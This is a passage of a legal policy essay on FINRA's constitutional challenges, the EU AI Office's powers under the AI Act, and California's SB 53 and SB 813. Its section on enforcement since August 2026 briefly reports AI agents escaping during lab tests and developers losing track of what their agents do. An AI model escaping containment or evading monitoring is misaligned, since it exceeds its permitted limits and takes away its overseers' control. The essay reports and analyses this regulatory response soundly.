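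The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can add to or delete from them, though Thomas notes that it rarely uses this power. It also hears appeals in disciplinary cases.

Eric Smith's case went through every stage. Smith, who ran a company in Michigan, had never registered with FINRA, but he controlled a brokerage that had. FINRA learned from a routine examination and investors' complaints that he had raised $130,000 from four people, and that one of the bond offerings he managed had relied on false or misleading statements. Its enforcement department filed a complaint, and FINRA ruled against him, ordered him to repay the money, and barred him from working with any member firm. Smith appealed to the SEC, which considers such cases afresh, and it upheld the order in August 2024. He then appealed to the Sixth Circuit, which must accept the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports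 them. In March 2026 the judges held that anyone who controls a member firm is subject to FINRA's discipline, whether or not they are registered.

FINRA cannot sue to collect a fine, so if a broker refuses to pay, the SEC has to take the matter to a federal court. FINRA does not need a court to enforce an expulsion, because a firm cannot legally trade without membership. Under FINRA's rules, applying to the SEC for review suspends a fine until the SEC decides the case, but does not suspend an expulsion.

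### The Alpine case

In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, had charged customers unreasonable fees and misused their money and securities. The panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to stop the conduct permanently. Alpine appealed within FINRA, and the appeal delayed the expulsion. It also sued FINRA on constitutional grounds. In April 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of disobeying the order to stop and began an expedited proceeding. If Alpine lost that proceeding, it could be expelled immediately.

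A district judge refused to intervene. The D.C. Circuit put the proceeding on hold in July 2023 and decided Alpine's appeal on 22 November 2024, in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*. Judge Patricia Millett's majority opinion dealt only with a preliminary injunction. Alpine therefore had to show that it would probably win and that, without the injunction, it would suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm a later judgment could not undo.

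The majority reasoned that because a firm must belong to FINRA to trade, FINRA can "effectively decide who can trade securities under federal law", so the private nondelegation doctrine required the SEC to keep control of that decision. The SEC could reverse an expulsion, but only after the firm had closed. Alpine could have asked the SEC to suspend the expulsion during the appeal, but the SEC could have refused, and its ruling on a suspension would not have decided whether the firm deserved to be expelled. The majority concluded that Alpine would probably win on this point. It also found the harm irreparable, because a brokerage that has lost its customers and staff does not get them back when the SEC rules in its favour a year later.

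The relief was narrow. FINRA could continue the expedited proceeding and order Alpine's expulsion, but the order could not take effect until the SEC had reviewed its merits or Alpine's time to apply for review had run out. The majority therefore required only a chance for SEC review before expulsion, not SEC approval. It did not decide whether FINRA's officials needed a government appointment, and it did not stop FINRA from investigating or holding hearings. The ruling may not help individual brokers either. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* quotes a passage saying that a person barred from trading can find other work while appealing to the SEC, but a trading firm cannot.

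Judge Justin Walker agreed that Alpine should win but would have stopped the whole proceeding. He objected that FINRA enforces federal law "without any initial approval from its supposed supervisor, the SEC". In his view, the violation begins when FINRA opens the case, before it imposes any penalty. The Fifth Circuit takes much the same view of the horseracing authority.

The judges also disagreed about harm. In 2023 the Supreme Court had described being subjected to an illegitimate proceeding, led by an illegitimate decision-maker, as a "here-and-now injury". Walker thought this was enough for an injunction. The majority answered that the 2023 case was about when a district court may hear a constitutional challenge, not when it should halt a proceeding. The majority's reading is more cautious and avoids stopping every FINRA case while courts decide whether FINRA is constitutional. Its weakness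 is that defending a long case is expensive, so a firm may settle before the SEC reviews it. Removing the threat of immediate closure greatly reduces the pressure to settle but doesn't eliminate it.

Alpine Securities (2025) asked the Supreme Court whether the proceeding itself was an irreparable injury and whether FINRA's structure and enforcement powers were constitutional. The Justice Department opposed the petition, calling the case an "especially poor vehicle for review" because Alpine had already obtained relief on its nondelegation argument, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* points out that the department did not defend FINRA's constitutional structure. The Court declined to hear the case, which left the injunction in place, and did not rule on the merits. The case returned to the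 district court, where Alpine's appointments claim was still pending in spring 2026.

### Review before and after a sanction

Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a FINRA order expelling a firm probably violates the private nondelegation doctrine if it takes effect before the SEC reviews it, but not if it waits for the SEC's decision. For example, if FINRA expels a firm for overcharging customers and the order takes effect that day, FINRA has closed a business on its own authority, and the SEC can only decide later whether it was right to do so. If the order waits for the SEC, FINRA has in substance made a recommendation, even if the evidence, panel and wording are the same.

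The Supreme Court's decision on the telephone subsidy fund, seven months later, is consistent with this. But that case concerned financial projections, and the justices did not hold that every private penalty needs approval in advance. The Sixth Circuit has since upheld the horseracing authority's penalties, which take effect at once unless an official suspends them. That ruling can be reconciled with the D.C. Circuit's because the two courts decided questions of different scope. Oklahoma and the other challengers asked the Sixth Circuit to strike down a statute in all its applications. Alpine also attacked FINRA's whole structure, but the D.C. Circuit ruled only on a single sanction that would have destroyed the firm.

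The timing of SEC review matters most when the SEC can't undo the harm from a sanction. The SEC can refund a fine, with interest if necessary. A suspended jockey can't get back the missed races but still has a career, while a firm that has closed may have no business to return to. The D.C. Circuit ruled only on expulsion, so a long suspension of a firm's business would be a reasonable next case.

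Prior review puts customers at risk. If FINRA was right about Alpine, the delay lets a firm that misused its clients' money keep handling it. In another disciplinary case, William Kielczewski filed a brief with the SEC in October 2023, and his appeal from its final order did not reach the D.C. Circuit until 2026. At that pace, a firm awaiting expulsion could stay open for years. The SEC could hear urgent cases faster or ask a federal court for an injunction against the firm. Either way, a public body would be in charge of the emergency, but the SEC would need the staff and the will to act quickly.

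### Whether FINRA's officials need a government appointment

Kielczewski's appeal raises the Appointments Clause question that the D.C. Circuit left open in *Alpine*. He asks the court to set aside the SEC's order upholding FINRA's discipline. The court had not scheduled oral argument by 22 July 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market law group, filed a brief supporting him.

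The brief first argues that FINRA is effectively a government agency. Congress requires it to enforce federal law, the SEC can change any of its rules, and a broker it bans loses her livelihood. Its self-funding proves little, since Congress may fund an agency without annual appropriations. The brief then argues that FINRA's work is executive, because it examines firms, investigates suspected offences and runs what amounts to a licensing scheme. This work is neither judging nor gathering facts for Congress. FINRA, which dates from 2007, also lacks the long history that sets the Federal Reserve apart.

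If both steps are right, FINRA's hearing officers at least had to be appointed by the President, a court or the head of a department. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's own administrative law judges were officers of the United States, and Judge Walker has called FINRA's hearing officers "near carbon copies" of them. In a student note in the *Minnesota Law Review*, Frank-Holzner (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider list of tasks that includes writing rules and issuing advisory opinions.

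The opposing argument relies on the SEC's authority over FINRA. In Smith's case, FINRA told the Sixth Circuit that it acts "subordinately" to the SEC, as an "aid". If so, the decisions that matter legally are made by the SEC's commissioners, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Smith accepted this and withdrew his appointments and nondelegation claims, so the court did not rule on it. FINRA's description fits a fine, which is on hold during SEC review, better than a ban that takes effect immediately. Review by a superior also does not always defeat an appointments claim, since the SEC's administrative law judges were officers even though the SEC could review their decisions.

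A stronger reply is that FINRA is not part of the government. It does not meet the 1995 Amtrak decision's test for a government entity, because the government appoints none of its directors. The Washington Legal Foundation quotes that decision's warning against evading the Constitution by "resorting to the corporate form" but does not apply its test. A 2015 Amtrak case might help Kielczewski slightly, because the Supreme Court also considered who defined the railway's mission, supervised its budget and specified its daily operations. Some courts now weigh all such factors together, according to the Congressional Research Service. Federal law shapes FINRA's mission, but its board and funding still weigh against treating it as part of the government.

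The foundation argues that, after the ruling that let the President dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, Congress could replace the commission with a private "Federal Trade Corporation" that licensed every business in interstate commerce and whose officials no President could remove. The worry that Congress could avoid presidential control by labeling an agency private is fair, but the foundation also says in its brief that such a body would "surely" breach the private nondelegation doctrine. A lawful version would need a government supervisor, as FINRA has in the SEC, and the President could dismiss that supervisor's leaders.

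A ruling for Kielczewski would not necessarily close FINRA. If the only defect was how the hearing officers were chosen, the SEC's commissioners could perhaps appoint them, although FINRA would then be harder to describe as private. A ruling that applied to FINRA's board would be much more disruptive. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, makes the same objection to proposals to copy FINRA for AI.

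### The state actor question

Even if FINRA is private and its staff are not officers, a court could still treat it as a "state actor", a private body whose conduct counts as the government's for the purpose of constitutional rights. This would matter most to a broker who is also under criminal investigation. FINRA can bar someone who refuses to answer its questions, and courts have generally held that, as a private body, it does not have to respect the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination as a government agency would.

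Congress requires FINRA to use a "fair procedure", which gives brokers some statutory protection. The argument for giving them constitutional protection as well rests mainly on compulsion. A club can set its own terms for people who choose to join, and nineteenth-century courts treated an exchange's rules as a contract with its members. FINRA membership is harder to treat as a contract because federal law forbids anyone to work in the trade without it. The arguments against are that a ruling that FINRA is a state actor would bring constitutional litigation into thousands of routine disputes, and that close government regulation of a body does not by itself make the body's acts the government's.

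Alpine's remaining claims could produce a ruling on this. Bloomberg Law reported that the reasoning in such a ruling might extend to individual brokers, and that at least two suits by individuals were pending in federal courts, one in North Carolina.

### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in suits of the kind that English common-law courts heard in the eighteenth century. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the SEC must seek civil penalties for securities fraud in court, where the defendant can have a jury, and can no longer impose them through its in-house judges. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that the justices did not rule on the SEC's bar of George Jarkesy from the industry, or on an order to give up nearly $685,000 in gains.

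The decision was about the SEC, and FINRA fines people too. Smith argued in the Sixth Circuit that he should have had a jury. He lost because he had never raised the point with the SEC, which the statute requires. Judge Chad Readler nevertheless wrote that Smith "may well have been entitled to a jury trial", and went through the reasons:

- FINRA now said that it was only an aid to the SEC, so the court should treat the SEC as the body imposing the sanction, as in *Jarkesy*.
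- The charges resembled common-law fraud, and included two of the provisions that the SEC had enforced against Jarkesy.
- Restitution can be a remedy that needs no jury when it returns particular, traceable money. Smith's company had apparently spent the investors' money, and he had to pay FINRA if the victims could not be found, which made the order look more like an ordinary money judgment.

These remarks do not bind later courts. Judge Bloomekatz agreed with the result but declined to join them because Congress had told judges not to consider objections that the SEC never heard. Her criticism is procedurally sound, but it does not show that Readler was wrong about the Seventh Amendment. The court issued an amended opinion on 16 June 2026, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Mark Cuban, Legal Groups Back Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026)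 reported that the businessman Mark Cuban and several legal groups urged the court to reconsider a few days later. Kielczewski's position is better than Smith's on whether the SEC heard the objection, because he raised the right to a jury in his brief to the agency.

The SEC and FINRA answer that brokers consent to go without a jury, as people do when they agree to arbitration, and that brokers have settled disputes inside their exchanges since the 1790s. Readler thought this argument failed against Smith, who had tried to stay out of FINRA altogether. Murphy went further and doubted that it works even against members, because Congress makes them choose between their constitutional protections and their occupation. He thought the old common-law right to follow a lawful trade was a better starting point than a comparison with parole, where the state may attach conditions to a freedom it did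 not have to grant. If trading securities were a similar favour, Congress could attach almost any condition to it, but by the same logic it could impose arbitration on anyone who works for a living. He left the question open, and the Supreme Court has no settled test for it.

If Readler's reasoning prevailed, FINRA would probably keep its power to fine firms for poor records or inadequate capital, because those violations have no close equivalent in common-law fraud. Fraud cases would change, and the SEC could cancel FINRA's sanction and sue in federal court, the remedy Readler said it could have offered Smith.

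FINRA's lawyers defend its powers against the nondelegation claim by stressing that the SEC makes the real decision, but the more convincing this argument is, the more a FINRA fine for fraud resembles the SEC penalty in *Jarkesy*. Requiring the SEC to review sanctions before they take effect would strengthen the resemblance. Prior review may be enough to make an expulsion lawful, since *Jarkesy* did not decide whether exclusion from an industry requires a jury, but a large fine for fraud could still be open to challenge.

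## The European AI Office and the AI Act

FINRA and the horseracing authority are private, so American courts ask whether a government agency controls them. The European Union has mostly avoided that question for advanced AI by giving the power to enforce its rules to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which works through an internal department called the AI Office. The Commission's legal authority is fairly secure, apart from a disputed power to act in emergencies. Its independence is more doubtful, because the AI Office answers to a politician who is also responsible for Europe's "tech sovereignty".

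### The developer, the Code and the Commission

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable or widespread enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that the Commission is reviewing. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

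The first tier is the developer. It submits a Safety and Security Framework, Model Reports and any reports of serious incidents to the AI Office through a secure platform, according to the European Commission's guidance for providers.

The second tier is a Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared after consulting companies and other interested parties. The EU published it on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It commits developers to having qualified outside evaluators test a model in addition to in-house testing, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. The deadline for a first incident report is two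 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

This tier of oversight is less developed than its equivalents in other industries. IMPRESS hears complaints against its members and FINRA can expel its own, but no industry body polices signatories of the Code. The outside evaluators work for the company whose model they test, and the company can influence them because it can choose a different evaluator next time.

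Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports both, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk.

### What the Commission can demand

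The Commission's powers become more intrusive in stages. Article 91 lets it request the documents a developer must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access to the model, including its source code.

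Until August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), now allow it to ask for model weights, access to the hosting infrastructure and the same internal access that employees have. It can also require a developer to switch off logging that would reveal the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable.

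Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert is not independent. In its response to the draft rules, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the technology lobby group CCIA Europe complained that panel members could raise an alert about a model and then evaluate it. Article 92 expressly lets the Commission appoint experts from the panel, although the group argued that the Act does not give the panel this task. The worry about impartiality is reasonable, and the Commission could address it by choosing evaluators who had no part in the alert.

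Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these requests, ignoring one can lead to a fine. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Article 93's provision on bringing developers into compliance covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as keeping technical documents and appointing a European representative, but omits the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. If a developer assessed a dangerous model carelessly, the Commission could fine the developer, but could require it to reduce the risk only after an evaluation had raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission could also ask for the model's withdrawal, though that would be a drastic response to a poor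 risk assessment.

Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or obstructs the Commission, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The implementing regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft, and limits the reply to 50 pages. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and two months for complex cases. The developer also has a right to see the Commission's evidence. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full documents under a duty of confidentiality, while the developer itself receives versions without other firms' secrets.

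A fined developer can appeal to the EU courts, which have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine and can cancel, reduce or increase it. For other decisions, such as a demand to withdraw a model, the courts can annul an unlawful decision but can't substitute their own, and they generally give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions. A court challenge does not automatically suspend the decision. A developer would have to ask a judge to suspend it and show urgency, much as Alpine did in Washington.

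### The dispute over emergency orders

The Commission's most contestable power comes from the implementing regulation. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures against a developer that appears to have broken the Act, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. These measures can keep a model off the market. CCIA Europe argued in April 2026 that the Act permits such orders only against AI systems (the products companies build on models), and that an implementing regulation cannot add a power the Act does not contain. The Commission kept the provision when it adopted the rules in July.

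Liberty won its case on the same kind of argument, and the Indian publishers have relied on it too. The text partly supports the lobby group's argument. The Commission based the regulation on two clauses of the Act, one on arrangements for evaluations and the other on arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither mentions banning a model before such proceedings have begun. The power to ask for a model's withdrawal is in Article 93, which contains no clause on implementing rules.

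The Commission can answer that Article 93 already lets it seek a withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate", without opening proceedings first. The new provision would then only add a faster procedure to a power the legislature had already granted. The Commission could also cite *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that it could order interim measures in competition cases although the governing regulation did not mention them. The Court inferred this power from the Commission's authority to end infringements, because a final decision might otherwise come too late. It limited the power to urgent and temporary measures.

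The Commission probably has the better argument under *Camera Care*, at least for a short ban on a model that poses a serious danger. A long ban would be harder to defend, especially over a breach of Article 55, given the gap in Article 93. Article 94 of the Act partly answers the lobby group's other complaint, that the new provision gives developers no right to be heard. It extends to model developers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law, including a hearing, although an authority can postpone the hearing until after an urgent measure takes effect.

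### Meroni and the limits on delegation

EU law also limits how far an institution can hand its powers to another body. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, subsidised imported scrap metal through a levy on steelmakers. It left two private bodies to run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment, and the Court of Justice annulled the demand in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958).

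The judges held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, which a court could check against objective criteria. It could not delegate broad discretion over economic policy, because the treaty had made the High Authority responsible for those choices. It also could not exempt the private bodies from its own duties, such as giving reasons for decisions. The American private nondelegation doctrine has a similar aim but applies only to private bodies, whereas *Meroni* also came to limit delegation to the EU's public agencies.

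The Court relaxed that constraint somewhat in 2014. After the financial crisis, an EU regulation gave the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a public agency, emergency power to ban short selling, which is selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. In *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*, the Court upheld the power because the regulation defined it precisely and courts could review its use. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. It had to consult other bodies, and a ban expired after three months unless ESMA renewed it.

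These cases have little bearing on the AI Office because it is legally part of the Commission. SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's provision that references to the Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission". When AI Office officials send a developer a list of questions, the Commission is therefore using the power the legislature gave it, not delegating that power to another body.

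The Commission can let one commissioner or a senior official take routine steps in an investigation, but the Court held in a 1994 competition case, *Commission v BASF*, that the commissioners must adopt a decision finding an infringement together. On that reasoning, a fine under the AI Act needs the approval of the full college of commissioners, including those responsible for trade and industry.

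*Meroni* could still matter for outside evaluators. The Commission keeps its discretion if experts test a model and it decides how to respond to their report. But if the law made the model's withdrawal follow automatically from the experts' verdict, a developer could argue that the experts were making policy. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies seeking industry-led standards, which could raise a similar objection. *Meroni* does not prevent companies from proposing standards, but a private body with discretion to decide which models are safe enough to sell would closely resemble the Brussels scrap agencies in that case.

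### What a signature on the Code is worth

The Code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, not a separate source of law. Article 101 does not list breaking the Code as a ground for a fine. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to prove a breach of the Act itself, and could use the broken commitment as evidence.

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of the AI Office, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts to test them. Article 55 requires evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but it does not say that outsiders must carry them out. The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the Code. Virkkunen may have been speaking loosely, or the Commission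 may believe that nobody can meet Article 55 today without outside testing. A developer that had not signed the Code could dispute that requirement in court, where the judges would interpret the Act for themselves.

Meta raised a broader objection in July 2025, when it refused to sign the Code on the grounds that it contained measures going far beyond the Act. This objection is weak because the Code is voluntary, and a company may promise more than the law requires. It would be much stronger if the Commission treated the Code as the only acceptable way to comply, similar to how India's ministry made the Press Council's norms binding. The EU legislature avoided that problem by providing for codes in the Act itself and letting developers show compliance by other means.

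Signing still has consequences, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The article does not specify whether signing should lower the fine because the company accepted stricter standards, or raise it because the company broke a promise.

Industry's part in the drafting creates less of a constitutional problem than it did in *Carter Coal*, because no developer can bind another through the Code. A subtler risk is that officials with limited technical knowledge will come to treat the Code as the full meaning of the Act, so that whatever the companies resisted during the consultation goes unenforced. Using independent drafters reduced this risk, and the Scientific Panel could reduce it further by telling the Commission when newer models have made the Code outdated.

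### Two standards of independence

Article 70 of the Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The Act has no similar requirement for the AI Office, whose staff work under the authority of Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. The EU has often required more independence of national regulators than of its own bodies, notably in data protection.

An EU directive required the authorities that policed companies' use of personal data to act with "complete independence", but Germany's federal states had put theirs under government supervision. Germany argued that the directive meant independence from the companies they oversaw, and that democracy required ministers to answer for the authorities' work. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice disagreed, holding that complete independence meant freedom from any outside influence, direct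 or indirect, including the government's. The Court did not need proof that a minister had interfered, because the mere risk of political influence could make officials adjust their decisions in advance. It also noted that a government might want to favour companies that were important to the local economy.

The Court answered the objection about democracy by saying that a parliament could still appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers in law and require reports from it. Four years later, it held that Hungary had broken the same rule by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. The U.S. Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view of democratic accountability in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

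The German test does not apply to the AI Office, because the Court was interpreting a duty that a directive placed on member states. It is also uncertain how far the ruling governs national AI authorities, because Article 70 omits the word "complete". If the test did apply to the AI Office, the Office would fail it, since its staff take instructions from the Commission's political leadership. Virkkunen might want to be lenient with a European developer that the EU hopes will compete with American firms, or with an American one during trade talks.

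The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so the French or Irish government cannot lawfully order Commissioner Virkkunen to drop a case. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot remove an individual commissioner for being too strict with one company. The EU budget pays for the AI Office, which protects it from pressure from large fee-payers. But the Office has no protection from the Commission's other aims.

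### The case for and against a separate agency

A separate agency with a fixed-term director could enforce the Act without considering trade or industrial policy. This independence has become more important since President Trump accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Even if the Commission dropped a case on its merits, outsiders would have reason to suspect a political bargain. An agency could also build a specialised staff and give its evaluators a separate chain of command from the officials who promote European AI. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, a small number for overseeing the companies that train the most advanced models.

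The main legal argument against an agency comes from *Meroni*. Article 93 allows a model's withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate", a much vaguer test than ESMA's for banning short sales. Deciding whether a risk justifies depriving every European customer of a model requires the kind of broad judgment that the Court has been reluctant to let agencies make. The legislature would have to write narrower conditions, though nobody can predict which capabilities will be dangerous in three years. Alternatively, the agency could propose a measure and the Commission could decide. Banking already works in a similar way. In *Commission v Single Resolution Board* (2024), the Court held that the agency's plan for winding up a failing bank had no binding legal effect until the Commission endorsed it. But if the Commission keeps the final decision on AI models, that decision will again be open to political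 influence.

Creating an agency also raises practical objections. It would take years, and staff would spend part of that time on the transition instead of on current cases. The boards of EU agencies usually include representatives of the member states, which have their own industries to protect. A small agency might also find it harder than the Commission to stand up to a company that has the US government's support.

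A more modest reform looks preferable for now. The legislature could leave the final decision with the Commission but protect the AI Office's evaluators from instructions about their findings. It could also require the Commission to publish its reasons whenever it departs from their advice, including when it declines to act for political reasons. Since the evaluators would have no power to impose measures, the reform would not conflict with *Meroni*.

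### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

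The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and can challenge only a formal decision in court. Article 91 of the AI Act does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A developer that wanted to test the Commission's powers early could therefore argue that even a "simple" request is a binding act that the courts can review.

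The Commission then turned to the summer's hacking incidents, which included the attack on Hugging Face. On 31 July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before they became public, according to Reuters (Foo, 2026). By November Virkkunen was less satisfied. She confirmed to journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, but said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises them: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

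The Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It had not fined either company.

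Checking those answers will be difficult. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The Commission is preparing secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

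If proceedings follow, the companies will probably argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market and the models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October. The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release. Virkkunen has said the rules apply throughout a model's life cycle.

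The companies have a stronger defence for models they never released in Europe, because Article 55 applies to providers, which the Act defines largely by what they place on the market. If a model was already on sale when it escaped from a test, the Commission can more plausibly treat the escape as evidence that the developer had underestimated the model's risks. A company's defence may therefore vary between incidents, depending on the model and when it went on sale.

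## California's AI reporting law and its independent verifiers

California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives its officials much less power than the European Commission, which can test a developer's model and tell the company to withdraw it. Under SB 53, state officials receive reports and can sue a large developer that fails to file one or breaks its own safety rules, but they cannot set those rules. In September 2026 the state added a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that a state agency will designate to check AI systems. The first draft would have let these assessors shield a developer from lawsuits, but the final law gives them hardly any legal power.

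### What developers must disclose

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

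| Document | Who must produce it | When | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | Company website |
| Model report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Company website |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
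| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the company's precautions, the security of the model's weights and the use of outside assessors. The company decides what to write about each one, and no state official can send the framework back, even if it sets a threshold so high that no model will reach it.

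Once a large developer publishes its framework, however, it is legally bound to follow it. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation for late or missing incident reports also applies if the developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish or file another required document, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A precise promise is therefore riskier for a company than a vague one. A company can still weaken a promise if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million.

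Neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the Attorney General can approve or reject a framework, order a test, inspect a model or delay its release under SB 53. The Office also has no power to demand the test results behind a summary. (The Attorney General's powers of investigation, which he used after the Hugging Face attack, come from other laws.)

One draft of SB 53 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the Attorney General, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Legislature dropped the requirement. The committee listed six other recent California bills that had proposed AI audits, and by July 2026 none had become law with its audit requirement intact. The committee thought the main obstacle was that nobody had settled who could conduct audits, what standards auditors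 should apply and how to keep them independent. Four trade associations had told legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent".

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 was supposed to help fill that gap, although it began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private certification of AI models. The official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the committee analyses show how the scheme changed:

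| Version | Who designates the private body | Who writes the standards | What its approval does in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | The private body | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | The private body, within minimum requirements set by the Attorney General | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | The private body | No special effect |
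| June 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | The commission | No special effect at first; relevant evidence after July amendments |
| Signed, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No state standards; verifiers propose their own methods | Relevant evidence, not conclusive |

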